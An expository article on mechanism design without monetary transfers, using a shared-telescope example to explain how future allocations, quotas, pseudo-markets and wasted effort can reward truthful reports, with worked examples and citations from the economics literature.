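# Repeated allocation without monetary transfers: how future allocations can reward truthful reports

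## Why truthful reporting is hard when nobody can pay

Repeated allocation without monetary transfers is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-writer does not. A planner repeatedly decides who gets something scarce, such as a night on a telescope or a share of donated food, but only the claimants know how much they want it each time. If the planner could charge for it, the price would discourage them from exaggerating. Here the planner can neither charge nor pay claimants, so the only way to encourage honesty is to treat them better or worse in other allocations, usually later ones.

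### Two laboratories, one telescope

Two laboratories share a telescope that only one can use on a given night. Each night is worth either 3 or 1 to each laboratory, with equal probability, and the values are independent across laboratories and nights. Each laboratory learns its own value at dusk, but the planner who assigns the night can learn it only by asking.

Telescopes are a common example in this literature, partly because real ones fit the description. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos, 2023) describes astronomers who detect a brief event with a small instrument and need a large one before the event ends, which nobody could have scheduled months ahead. *Genetic algorithm for robotic telescope scheduling* (2010) describes observatories where each funding group receives a fixed share of time based on what it contributed. If two groups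 have equal shares and one takes the first of two nights, the other gets the second.

Taking turns is fair but wasteful. If both values were public, the planner would give each night to the laboratory that values it more. At least one laboratory has a value of 3 with probability 3/4, and otherwise both have a value of 1, so the average night would yield 3 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 2.5. Taking turns yields only 2, the average value of a night to the laboratory that holds it. The half-unit difference arises because the values differ on half of all nights, and on half of those the rota gives the night to the laboratory that values it less, which loses 2 units of value each time.

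The loss can be much worse. Banerjee and colleagues consider n claimants who each have a use for the item with probability 1/n. With ten laboratories, at least one needs the telescope on about 65% of nights, but under a rota the laboratory whose turn it is needs it on only 10%.

Suppose the planner asks both laboratories how much they value a single night, gives it to the one with the higher report, and settles ties with a coin toss. A laboratory with a value of 1 can improve its chances by claiming 3, and loses nothing by doing so. Both laboratories therefore claim 3 whatever their values, the coin decides, and the planner again gets an average value of 2. Blanchard and Jaillet (2024) write in *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* that such reports "carry virtually no information".

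### Mechanisms, reports and truth

A laboratory's *private value* is what the night is worth to it, which it alone knows, and its *report* is whatever it tells the planner. A *mechanism* is a rule, announced in advance, that turns the reports into an allocation. Economists call the claimants *agents*. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* when each agent does best by reporting truthfully if the others do too.

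That condition comes in several strengths. In a *strategyproof* mechanism, reporting truthfully is an agent's best choice whatever the others report. *Bayesian* incentive compatibility is weaker and requires only that truthful reporting be best on average over the values the others might have, if those others are truthful. In repeated play, an agent can also condition a lie on everything that has happened so far. Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun (2019), in *Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money*, therefore require *perfect Bayesian* incentive compatibility. In every round, and after every possible history of reports and allocations, including those in which the agent has lied, truthful reporting from then on must be at least as good for the agent as any other plan, if the others are truthful.

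By the *revelation principle*, any result that a mechanism can reach in equilibrium, where no agent gains by switching strategy alone, can also be reached by a mechanism in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium. We can therefore study only truthful mechanisms without missing a better rule that lets the laboratories bluff and haggle over the telescope. To see why, suppose the agents have settled on equilibrium strategies under some mechanism. A new mechanism could ask each agent for its value and then play that agent's old strategy on its behalf. If an agent could gain by lying to the new mechanism, it could have gained under the old one by acting as though it had the other value, so the old strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism and produces the same outcome as before, though the new mechanism may have other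 equilibria too.

The same incentive to lie limits every rule for allocating a single night. Let P(3) and P(1) be a laboratory's chances of getting the night after reporting a value of 3 or 1. Both values are positive, so a laboratory always wants the larger chance. If P(3) exceeds P(1), a laboratory with a value of 1 will report 3, and if P(1) exceeds P(3), a laboratory with a value of 3 will report 1. A truthful mechanism must therefore make the two chances equal, so a laboratory's report cannot affect its own chance of winning. Each laboratory's expected value is then 2 times that chance, and since the chances across laboratories add up to at most 1, the total is at most 2. Balseiro and colleagues state more generally that a planner with one allocation and no payments can do no better than pick the agent with the highest expected value. (The planner can still use reports to identify agents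 with no use for the item, since they lose nothing by admitting it.) Impossibility theorems from the 1970s establish similar limits well beyond telescopes.

The *first best* is the 2.5 that the planner would get if values were public, and the *welfare gap* is the first best minus what a mechanism achieves, here 0.5 a night. Adding the two laboratories' utilities assumes that a 3 means the same thing to both. Onyeze, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* that there is no natural common scale without money, and part of the literature avoids adding utilities for that reason.

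Taking reports at face value and accepting some lying may be the worse option for a planner. Salamat, Sinclair and Seyed M.R. (2026), in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, study a planner who divides a resource among agents arriving one after another, as a nonprofit might. In their numerical experiments, ignoring strategic reporting could lead to substantially greater losses than accepting the restrictions that make truthful reporting worthwhile.

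### What a price would do

When laboratories can pay, truthful reporting can be rewarded within a single night's allocation. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed that the winner of a sealed-bid auction pay the second-highest bid instead of its own. A laboratory's bid then decides whether it wins but not what it pays. Suppose a laboratory that values the night at 1 bids 3. If the other laboratory bids 1, the first wins and pays 1, gaining nothing, just as it would have by bidding truthfully. If the other bids 3, the first wins half the time and then pays 3 for something worth 1 to it. Bidding too low doesn't help either, because it can only lose the laboratory nights that would have cost less than they were worth. Bidding truthfully is therefore best whatever the other laboratory does, and the night goes to the one that values it more,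 a property that Maskin credits Vickrey with establishing for private values in general. Balseiro and colleagues note that repeating the generalised form of this auction, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, achieves the first best in every period.

The payment, which is the second-highest bid, averages 1.5, so the laboratories keep only 1 of the 2.5 units they generate, less than the 2 they would share by tossing a coin. But the planner can return the money by giving each laboratory a fixed refund of 0.75 a night, whatever it bids. The refund does not change their incentives, and it matches the payments on average, so the laboratories end up with the full 2.5.

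Payments are ruled out for different reasons in different cases. Often nobody has a clear right to collect them. Lin, Fikioris and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*, observe that a shared telescope belongs to no single agent. Guo and Hörner (2020), in *Dynamic Allocation without Money*, give antipoverty programmes as a case where claimants have little cash left after subsistence, so willingness to pay would be a poor measure of need even if charging were acceptable. Law forbids payment for some things, such as organs for transplant, and ethics or awkwardness discourages it for others. Balseiro and colleagues mention medical resources, where payment is controversial, and conference rooms, where it would be odd. Blanchard and Jaillet add school places and food banks. The theory takes the ban on payments as given, without evaluating it.

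### Charging in future nights

If the planner must assign the telescope again tomorrow, it can use future allocations in place of payments. A laboratory that claims 3 tonight can receive less telescope time later, and the planner must decide how much less.

The higher report still wins, and a coin toss still settles ties. If the other laboratory is truthful, it reports 3 half the time and 1 half the time. A report of 3 then always wins against a 1 and wins half the time against a 3, so its overall chance of winning is 3/4. A report of 1 always loses to a 3 and wins half the time against a 1, so its overall chance is 1/4.

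| Report | Chance of getting the night | Worth to a laboratory with value 3 | Worth to a laboratory with value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Gain from reporting 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Let c be the future utility that a laboratory gives up by reporting 3 instead of 1, measured in tonight's units. A laboratory with a value of 1 stays honest if 0.25 ≥ 0.75 − c, that is, if c is at least 0.5. A laboratory with a value of 3 stays honest if 2.25 − c ≥ 0.75, that is, if c is at most 1.5. Truthful reporting is therefore best for both exactly when

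0.5 ≤ c ≤ 1.5.

A charge below this range leaves laboratories a reason to exaggerate, while one above it deters the laboratory that really needs the night. Because the range is wide, a planner who cannot set the charge precisely has some room for error.

The charge could also be a cash fee of between 0.5 and 1.5 for each report of 3, since the derivation doesn't depend on what form the charge takes. *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2015), an earlier version of Guo and Hörner's study, contains the simplest case with money. A single claimant places either a low or a high value on a good, and the cost of supplying it lies between the two. Any fixed price between the two values makes the claimant buy exactly when the good is worth more than it costs to supply. With values of 1 and 3, the price could be anything from 1 to 3. In the telescope example, both limits are halved because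 a high report raises the chance of winning by 0.5, whereas buying the good raises the chance of getting it from 0 to 1.

Two nights are enough to show how future allocation can reward truthful reports. Suppose the planner announces that if tonight's reports differ, the laboratory that reported 3 gets tonight and the other gets tomorrow, and that if they agree, a separate coin toss decides each night. Neither laboratory knows tomorrow's value yet, so each expects it to be worth 2. Reporting 3 instead of 1 lowers a laboratory's chance of getting tomorrow by 1/2, from 1 to 1/2 if the other reports 3 and from 1/2 to 0 if the other reports 1. The expected loss is therefore 1 unit, well within the range that makes truthful reporting best. This holds whatever the other laboratory reports, so the rule is strategyproof. The rule raises tonight's expected value from 2 to 2.5. Tomorrow's stays at 2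 because there is no later night whose allocation could penalize a false report.

That calculation gives tomorrow's utility the same weight as tonight's. Agents usually care somewhat less about later rewards. The *discount factor* δ, a number below 1, is the weight they give to a unit of utility next round relative to one now. A unit two rounds away has weight δ², and so on. Under the two-night rule, the loss tomorrow therefore counts as δ instead of 1. It deters lying only if δ is at least 0.5, so a less patient laboratory will still claim 3.

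Patience matters more over an unlimited run of nights. Balseiro and colleagues multiply discounted totals by 1 − δ to get an average per night. In those units, the future average after a report of 1 must exceed the one after a report of 3 by at least 0.5 × (1 − δ)/δ and at most 1.5 × (1 − δ)/δ. That difference is between 0.056 and 0.167 a night at δ = 0.9, and between 0.005 and 0.015 at δ = 0.99. Patient agents respond to such small differences because they last for so many nights.

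All of this depends on *commitment*, the planner's ability to bind itself to future allocations. If a laboratory gives way tonight because it expects a later allocation, and the planner then changes its mind, the laboratory gets nothing in return for its honesty.

Even a planner who always honours such a debt, called the agent's *promised utility*, is worse off than one who can pay money. Balseiro and colleagues point out that with money a planner can deliver any non-negative promised utility by paying it. Without money, the planner can give a laboratory at most every night from now on, worth 2 a night on average, and at least none. The planner therefore cannot offer more to a laboratory that already expects every future night, and cannot punish lying by one that expects none.

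Rewarding a laboratory with future nights also tends to waste some of their value. Under the first-best allocation, each laboratory averages 1.25 a night. Suppose the planner rewards laboratory A by giving it a coming night outright, without asking for reports. A's expected value for that night rises from 1.25 to 2, while B's falls from 1.25 to zero, so the total falls by 0.5. A cash payment of 0.75 from B to A would have given A the same gain without reducing the total. If the planner instead punished B by leaving the telescope idle, the night's entire value would be lost.

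The planner can reward or penalise a laboratory to a limited extent without lowering the total, by choosing who gets the telescope when the two values are equal. This happens on half of all nights. If A wins every tie, A's average rises by 0.5 a night, B's falls by 0.5, and the total stays at 2.5. A report of 3 still raises each laboratory's chance of winning by a half, so the range for the charge stays the same. Blanchard and Jaillet find that ties and near-ties largely determine how small the welfare gap can be, since they let the planner reward or penalise an agent with little loss of welfare. But ties can shift only half a unit a night. To shift more, the planner has to give A nights that B values more, which lowers the total.

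## What a single truthful allocation can achieve without payments

The best-known limit on truthful decisions without payments comes from voting theory. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved it in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite did so independently in 1975.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns a group that must choose one outcome. Each member reports a ranking of the possible outcomes, and a fixed rule turns the reports into a choice. If members may hold any ranking, at least three outcomes can win, and the rule uses no randomness, then the rule is strategyproof only if it is *dictatorial*, meaning that one particular member always gets its favourite among the outcomes that can win.

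The Borda count, an ordinary voting rule, can reward a voter for lying. With four candidates, each ballot gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and none to its last. Alice ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, while Bob and Carol both rank them c, b, d, a. If all three vote truthfully, c wins with 7 points and b comes second with 6. If Alice instead reports b, a, d, c, then b wins with 7 points to c's 6, and she prefers b to c.

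The proof is short for two members who never rank outcomes equally. With the first member's report held fixed, the second member's menu is the set of outcomes it could bring about by changing its own report. Under a strategyproof rule, the second member always gets its favourite outcome on this menu, since otherwise it could get that outcome by lying.

The menu must include the first member's favourite, x. Some pair of reports produces x, so when the second member makes its report from that pair, the first member can get x by making the other report. The first member must therefore also get x by reporting truthfully.

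The menu also depends only on x, not on how the first member ranks everything else. Suppose two rankings that both put x first led to different menus, and only one of the menus included z. If the second member ranked z first and x second, the ranking whose menu included z would produce z, and the other would produce x. A first member whose true ranking produced z would then report the other ranking to get x, their first choice.

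Finally, the menu contains either x alone or every outcome that can win. Suppose it contained x and y but not z. Let the first member rank them x, z, y and the second rank them z, y, x. The second would choose y. But if the first member claimed that z was its favourite, z would be on the menu and the second would choose it. The first member prefers z to y, so it would gain by lying.

The first member is a dictator if the menu only ever contains their favourite, and the second member is a dictator if it always contains everything. A truthful rule can't switch between the two depending on what the first member reports. Suppose reporting x as favourite left only x on the menu, while reporting y left everything. A first member who ranked y, x, z and faced a second member who wanted z would then report x to avoid getting z.

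Every way around the theorem relaxes one of its assumptions. Majority voting works because it allows only two outcomes. Other rules work because some rankings never arise, either because the outcomes lie along a line or because agents care only about what they themselves receive. Allowing chance is of limited help, since Gibbard showed in 1977 that every strategyproof rule based on rankings is then a lottery over rules in which only one agent's report counts and rules in which only two outcomes can win. A planner can also settle for Bayesian incentive compatibility, which requires truthful reporting to be best only on average.

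Blanchard and Jaillet cite the theorem as an obstacle to allocating a resource once. Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to allocating a night on a telescope, because a laboratory that loses the night doesn't care which other laboratory wins it, so some rankings of the outcomes never arise. The single-item case therefore needs a separate proof.

### One item and any positive value

The proof for values of 3 and 1 extends to every positive value. An agent's expected utility is its value times its chance of winning, so every agent with a positive value wants to make the report that gives the highest chance. Truthful reporting can therefore be best for all of them only if every positive report gives the same chance. An agent with a negative value wants the lowest chance, and an agent with a value of zero is indifferent. Blanchard and Jaillet note that reports can therefore reveal at most whether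 a value is negative, zero or positive.

The loss from choosing a winner at random grows with the number of claimants. If values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a random winner values the item at 0.5 on average, however many people apply. The first best, which gives the item to the claimant who values it most, averages 0.67 with two claimants and 0.91 with ten.

The proof limits only how a laboratory's report affects its own chance of getting the night. The report could still determine which of two other laboratories gets it, but that helps only if the reporting laboratory knows something about their values.

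Economists often avoid adding up utilities by looking for *Pareto-efficient* allocations, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. This standard doesn't help decide who should get a single item because, as Cavallo (2014) points out in *Incentive Compatible Two-Tiered Resource Allocation Without Money*, every way of giving it away is Pareto efficient. Moving the item to someone else would hurt whoever had it.

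### Truthful rules that ignore how much agents care

With two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only make it more likely to win. But the vote doesn't measure how much each voter gains or loses. An upgrade to the telescope would pass even if it benefited two laboratories by 1 unit each and harmed a third by 10 units.

A truthful rule can also handle more than two options when preferences are *single-peaked*. This means that the options lie along a line, and each agent has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose three people who share a control room want it at 17, 20 and 24 degrees. If the thermostat is set to the average of their requests, the person who wants 24 can get it by asking for 35. If it is set to the median, the room is at 20, and asking for 35 changes nothing. Asking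 for less than 20 would make the room colder.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that a planner can vary this rule by adding fixed ballots. Two extra ballots at 15 degrees, for instance, make the lowest request win. Among rules that use only the agents' favourite points and treat all agents alike, these median rules are the only strategyproof ones. But they require the options to lie on a single line. If the group also chooses the humidity, and some people's ideal temperature depends on it, dictatorship can again be the only strategyproof rule. Border and Jordan proved this for quadratic utilities and rules that respect unanimous wishes.

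The median minimises the total distance between the outcome and the agents' favourite points. A planner might instead want to minimise the longest distance, say when placing a fire station along a road. In *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money* (2009), Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz asked how close a strategyproof rule can come to this minimum in the worst case. Without randomisation, even the best such rule can make the longest distance twice the minimum. Suppose two residents live at 0 and 1. The ideal site is 0.5, and a rule that always does better than twice the minimum must choose a point x strictly between 0 and 1. If the right-hand resident instead lives at x, the rule must choose a point strictly between 0 and x. That resident can then get the station built at x by claiming to live at 1.

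A lottery improves the ratio to 1.5, which Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved is the best possible. It picks each end with probability 1/4 and the midpoint with probability 1/2. If the right-hand resident exaggerates by a distance d, the right-hand site moves d further away with probability 1/4 and the midpoint moves d/2 closer with probability 1/2, so the resident's expected distance stays the same.

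Single-peaked preferences also arise when claimants can receive too much. In the model of Salamat and colleagues, each claimant reports its need once and never returns, so the planner can't reward it later. Each unit up to the claimant's true need d adds 1 to its payoff, and each unit beyond d subtracts α. The setting resembles the distribution of protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the nonprofit GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests in three weeks and allocated supplies based on what health facilities said they needed.

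Every truthful rule that doesn't use chance gives each claimant the quantity it likes best from a fixed set. If the planner offers only 2 or 5 crates and α is 1, a claimant needing 3 crates takes 2, and one needing 4 takes 5. Claimants switch from 2 to 5 when their need passes (2 + 5α)/(1 + α) = 3.5 crates. A *cap* offers every quantity up to some limit, so claimants get what they ask for up to that limit.

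The planner in this model cares about fairness, measured by the share of each claimant's need that it meets. With two claimants, a cap is the best truthful rule if α, which measures how much the first claimant dislikes excess relative to shortfall, is below a threshold that depends on the distribution of needs. The threshold is 1 if larger needs are at least as common as smaller ones over the range the planner can supply. A gap in the quantities offered wastes stock when α is low, because most claimants whose need falls in the gap take the larger quantity, but it can save stock when α is high. In an example with α = 10 and a stock of 0.45, the best cap is about 0.169 and scores about 0.35. Offering the first claimant anything up to 0.071, or exactly 0.176, scores about 0.37, because a claimant who needs slightly less than 0.167 takes 0.071 and leaves more for the second.

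Salamat and colleagues simulated a planner who applies the rule that would be best for honest claimants to claimants who lie. With three claimants and stock equal to 40% of expected need, the planner's fairness score was on average 36.4% lower than it would have been with honest claimants. The gap was smaller when stock was very scarce, because the rule gave little even to large requests, and when stock was plentiful, because claimants had little reason to lie.

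A planner can allocate indivisible goods by *serial dictatorship*, in which agents take turns, perhaps in an order drawn by lot, and each takes its favourite of the remaining goods. An agent's report doesn't affect which goods remain when its turn comes, so it should name its true favourite.

If each agent already owns an item, *top trading cycles* lets them exchange without making anyone worse off. Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published the procedure in 1974 and credited it to David Gale. Each agent points to the owner of the item it likes best, possibly itself. At least one closed loop must form. Everyone in a loop trades along it and leaves, and the remaining agents point again. Suppose laboratory A owns Monday and wants Tuesday, B owns Tuesday and wants Monday, and C owns Wednesday but would prefer either. A and B swap, and C keeps Wednesday. C can't prevent the swap by pointing elsewhere.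 An agent also loses nothing by trying for its best options first, because any chain of agents pointing to it stays in place until it trades.

*Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2017) characterises every truthful rule for dividing indivisible items between two agents with additive values, when the rule must allocate all the items and cannot use chance. Each such rule lets agents choose from prescribed bundles, offers them prescribed exchanges, or combines the two.

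These rules for indivisible goods can still waste much of the possible value. Suppose A values Monday at 10 and Tuesday at 9, while B values them at 10 and 0. If A chooses first, A takes Monday, B gets Tuesday, and the total value is 10. Giving Monday to B and Tuesday to A would have produced 19.

### Using a second good as money

With several goods, an agent can show how much it wants one by giving up some of another. *Targeting Without Transfers* (Tokarski, 2026) explains that a planner can learn agents' relative values this way, but not their absolute values. Suppose one agent values two goods at 1 and 2, and another values them at 10 and 20. The second agent needs both goods far more, but the two agents rank all bundles the same way, so no truthful rule can give one a better bundle without offering it to the other.

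Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 how to use relative values in a *pseudo-market*. Every agent gets the same budget of tokens and spends it on chances of receiving each good, at prices that make demand equal supply. Consider three laboratories and three nights, of which each laboratory can use one:

| | Dark night | Moonlit night | Cloudy night | Expected value, random assignment | Expected value, pseudo-market |
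|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3.33 | 4 |
| Laboratory B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3.33 | 4 |
| Laboratory C | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3.33 | 4 |

All three laboratories rank the nights in the same order, so a rule that uses only rankings and treats the laboratories alike must give each a one-third chance of every night. Suppose instead that each laboratory has 1 token to spend, and that the price of a guaranteed night is 2 tokens for the dark one, 1 for the moonlit one and 0 for the cloudy one. A and B each buy a one-half chance of the dark night and take the cloudy night otherwise. C prefers to buy the moonlit night outright. All three gain, and the total of 12 equals the first best.

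However, a laboratory's report also affects the prices. Cavallo notes that agents can manipulate the Hylland–Zeckhauser procedure except in the limit of a very large market, where no single report noticeably moves a price.

Even in a large market, equal budgets don't always maximise total utility. Tokarski shows that they do if values for two goods are independent and uniform over the same range. The best truthful rule then offers a fixed amount of one good or a fixed amount of the other, as the pseudo-market would. But sometimes the agents who need help most are also the least choosy. Tokarski cites evidence that poorer households are less choosy when they apply for affordable housing. In such cases, the planner can do better by adding a third option, a larger bundle containing equal amounts of both goods, which choosy agents turn down. The resulting allocation is somewhat inefficient, since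 agents who took the bundle could gain by trading with one another afterwards.

*Cardinal Bayesian allocation mechanisms without transfers* (Miralles, 2012) finds the rule that maximises expected total value among Bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms, for a limited number of agents and two objects that look equally valuable in advance. The rule combines lotteries, auctions and insurance to let agents trade their chance of getting one object for a larger chance of getting the other. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) proves that the rule's overall outcome is nevertheless Pareto inefficient, even though each allocation the lottery might select is efficient on its own. According to Tokarski, the difference between Miralles's optimum and the equal-budget market vanishes as the market grows, if the distribution of values meets an additional condition.

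Those results require the planner to know how values are distributed. Guo and Conitzer (2010), in *Strategy-proof Allocation of Multiple Items between Two Agents without Payments or Priors*, ask what a planner can guarantee without that knowledge. They scale each agent's values to add up to 1, because doubling all of an agent's values would not change its behaviour. They then measure the share of the first best that a mechanism achieves in the worst case. Splitting every item evenly guarantees only half the first best. For example, if each agent wants only one item and the two want different items, the first best is 2 and an even split gives 1.

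Their alternative gives one of the two agents, chosen by coin toss, a unit of artificial currency. That agent buys portions of the items at prices that rise as it buys more, and the other agent gets whatever remains. Rising prices encourage the buyer to take all of an item only if it values that item much more than the others. With two items, the best version they found guarantees 0.828 of the first best, and they calculate that no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than 0.841. As the number of items grows, the best guarantee from dictatorial rules like this one falls to 0.5, no better than an even split. *Positive Results for Mechanism Design without Money* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2013) presents a non-dictatorial rule for many divisible goods that guarantees more than 0.5, which no dictatorial rule can do.

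A second good can also help allocate a single scarce item if everyone has a more ordinary alternative. In Cavallo's example, one person can use a fast computing cluster and everyone else can use an ordinary one. Everyone values a place on the ordinary cluster at 1 and privately values the fast one at 1 or more. The person who reports the highest value gives up their ordinary place for a lottery ticket. If the second-highest report is s, the ticket wins the fast place with probability 1/s, and a losing ticket leaves its holder with nothing. Truthful reporting is best because someone with value v expects v/s from the ticket and 1 from the ordinary cluster, so they want the ticket only when v exceeds s.

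Because people risk getting nothing, the lottery rule can do worse than a random choice. For four people with values of 2, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2, the first best is 5, a random choice gives 4.63 on average, and the lottery rule gives 4.11. Without affecting incentives, Cavallo improves the rule by sharing out some of the chance that the fast cluster stands idle, but this raises the total only to 4.33. Cavallo also proves that for many common distributions, including the uniform and the normal, no strategyproof rule beats random choice. The lottery helps when a few people have exceptionally high values. In one such case with two people, it gets an expected 3.17 from the fast cluster, compared with 3 from random choice and a first best of 4.5.

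The planner can do much better if someone outside the group can use the forfeited ordinary places. For example, if values can't exceed 4, the planner can give each of the four highest reporters a one-quarter chance of the fast cluster in exchange for part of their claim to an ordinary place. In a large group, all four will have values close to 4, so it hardly matters which of them wins. The total approaches the first best as the group grows.

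### Paying with wasted effort

Queues and long application forms can also reveal who wants something most, but the effort they require benefits nobody. Economists call this wasted effort *money burning*. In *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, Hartline and Roughgarden (2008) ask when better information is worth the waste.

In the telescope example, each laboratory values the night at 3 or 1, and a charge of at least 0.5 for reporting 3 keeps both honest. Suppose the charge is a proposal that takes 0.5 units of effort to write. Each laboratory writes a proposal half the time, so together they waste an average of 0.5 a night. Giving the night to the laboratory that values it more, instead of tossing a coin, also gains an average of 0.5, so they end up no better off. If the high value were H instead of 3, the gain would be (H − 1)/4 and the waste would still be 0.5, so the proposals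 would be worthwhile only if H exceeded 3.

When values are continuous, what a single truthful allocation can achieve depends on the *hazard rate*, f(v)/(1 − F(v)), where F(v) is the share of agents with values up to v and f(v) is the density at v. Raising the chance of winning for agents at v also benefits everyone with a higher value, because they could claim v too. The inverse of the hazard rate is the number of these higher-value agents relative to the density at v. Hartline and Roughgarden show that an agent's expected utility, after subtracting the waste, equals the average over values of the product of its chance of winning and this inverse.

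If the hazard rate rises with value, a lottery is optimal. The planner would like to favour low values, but agents report truthfully only if a higher value never lowers their chance of getting the item, so the best the planner can do is give everyone an equal chance. If the hazard rate falls with value, as it does when a few values are very large, the item should go to whoever will burn the most. If the hazard rate does neither, the best choice may be a contest in which agents within some range of values have equal chances.

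*No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* (Noda and Okada, 2024) shows that in a large market, a lottery is best if and only if, for every possible burden t imposed on applicants, the average value is at least as high as the average of v − t among applicants whose value v exceeds t. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the average value is 0.5 and the average of v − t is (1 − t)/2, so a lottery is best. If one applicant in ten values the item at 20 and the rest value it at 1, the average value is 2.9, but a queue with a burden slightly above 1 leaves each person who joins it with nearly 19, so a lottery is not best.

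Queues are harder to justify when there are many different objects, because people who can choose among many options usually find one they like. Noda and Okada simulated a market with twice as many agents as objects and a distribution of values for which a contest is optimal when there is only one object. Serial dictatorship did better than the efficient contest once there were three objects, and with six or more it was almost as good as the best mechanism a neural network could find. Its advantage shrinks if each agent values all the objects similarly. But if agents agree about which objects are valuable, racing for them is especially wasteful, and if everyone's values are identical, the race uses up the entire benefit. Noda and Okada therefore propose that health authorities invite people to book vaccine appointments in a set order, instead of opening all the slots at once to whoever clicks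 fastest.

Money burning protects against the worst case much better than a lottery does. With k identical items and n agents, a lottery guarantees only k/n of the first best. Hartline and Roughgarden construct a rule whose guarantee shrinks only with the logarithm of n/k. For one item and 1,024 agents, their rule guarantees at least 1/22 of the first best, compared with 1/1,024 for the lottery.

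Mechanisms that use wasted effort in place of payments assume that the planner knows how much each agent loses from that effort. Cavallo objects that the loss from slow or degraded service probably depends on the same private values that the planner is trying to learn. Waiting raises a similar problem, since the people most willing to queue may not be the ones who lose little by queuing. *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) considers a planner who doesn't know how willingness to wait relates to the loss from waiting and wants the best worst-case result. That planner should hand out the goods at random and make nobody wait.

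## Rationing reports across many decisions

A *quota mechanism* fixes how often each agent may report each value. It lets a planner who faces many similar decisions learn who wants what without making anyone waste effort. Suppose the two laboratories share the telescope for 100 nights, and each must report a value of 3 on exactly 50 of them. If 50 of a laboratory's nights really are worth 3, it can report 3 on a night worth 1 only by reporting 1 on a night worth 3. Since a report of 3 raises its chance of winning by a half, the laboratory gains 0.5 on the first night and loses 1.5 on the second. It is therefore worse off if it exaggerates, even though the planner cannot check any single report.

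Economists had found special cases of the idea by 1982. That year, Robert Townsend studied a person with a steady income who could insure a risk-averse partner whose income varied. Without a limit on claims of low income, the partner would always make one. Townsend noted that limiting the number of these claims makes nearly efficient insurance possible. In 1992, Preston McAfee showed that when people take turns choosing from a large set of objects, the objects go mostly to those who value them most, under some symmetry assumptions. Because each choice uses up a turn, people choose what they want most.

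Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) extended the idea to almost any group decision in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, which *Econometrica* published in 2007. After seeing a proposal for votes that people can save for later, they had been trying to find out whether a simple voting problem had a fully efficient solution.

### The linking mechanism

The planner faces K copies of the same decision. Each agent has a private value for every copy, and its total utility is the sum of its utilities from the copies. Values are independent across agents and across copies. The planner knows the probability of each value but not the agents' actual values. A *social choice function* specifies the outcome the planner wants for each combination of values.

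The planner first multiplies K by the probability of each value, rounding if necessary, to set a quota for how many times each agent must report that value. Each agent then reports a value for every copy and must meet each quota exactly. Finally, the planner applies the social choice function to the reports on each copy, as if they were true.

An agent can't always be completely honest under this rule. A laboratory with 53 nights worth 3 must report 1 on three of them. Jackson and Sonnenschein call a strategy *approximately truthful* if the agent lies on as few copies as the quota allows. This definition later needed correcting.

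### Two voters who care more about some proposals

Jackson and Sonnenschein illustrate the mechanism with a vote. Suppose Alice and Bob must adopt or reject each proposal in a series. Each voter's value for a proposal is the utility of adopting it minus the utility of rejecting it, and is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The planner wants to adopt a proposal when the two values sum to more than zero, reject it when they sum to less, and toss a coin when they sum to zero.

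The right decision improves on a coin toss by half the size of the sum. Alice and Bob agree on half of all proposals, where the sum has an average size of 3, so these contribute 1/2 × 1.5 = 0.75 per proposal. On another quarter, they disagree and one cares more, so the sum has a size of 1 and the contribution is 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.125. The first best therefore gains 0.875 per proposal over a random choice.

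A majority vote with a coin toss for ties gains only 0.75. It decides every unanimous case correctly, but on one proposal in eight the voter who cares less wins the coin toss, and each such error reduces the gain by 1 unit.

The planner can't fix this by asking about a single proposal. If Bob is honest and the planner applies its social choice function, Alice's report changes the chance of adoption as follows:

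| Alice's report | Chance that the proposal passes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7/8 |
| 1 | 5/8 |
| −1 | 3/8 |
| −2 | 1/8 |

If Alice mildly supports a proposal, claiming 2 instead of 1 raises its chance by 1/4 and gains her 0.25. Under a quota, she must report each value on a quarter of the proposals, so claiming 2 on this one means reporting 1 on a proposal she strongly supports. She then loses 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 on that proposal. With the quota, she has to choose which proposals to report as mattering more to her, and she does best by choosing honestly.

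Linking just two proposals already improves the outcome. In a longer draft of the paper, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) let each voter support or oppose each proposal, but require the voter to mark one as mattering strongly and the other mildly. A voter who cares equally about both picks at random. Errors fall from one proposal in eight to one in sixteen, so the gain rises to 0.8125. If voters may also say that both proposals matter equally, errors fall to one in 32 and the gain rises to about 0.844. The gain approaches 0.875 as the number of proposals grows. However, *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions* proves that linking a finite number of votes cannot achieve full efficiency.

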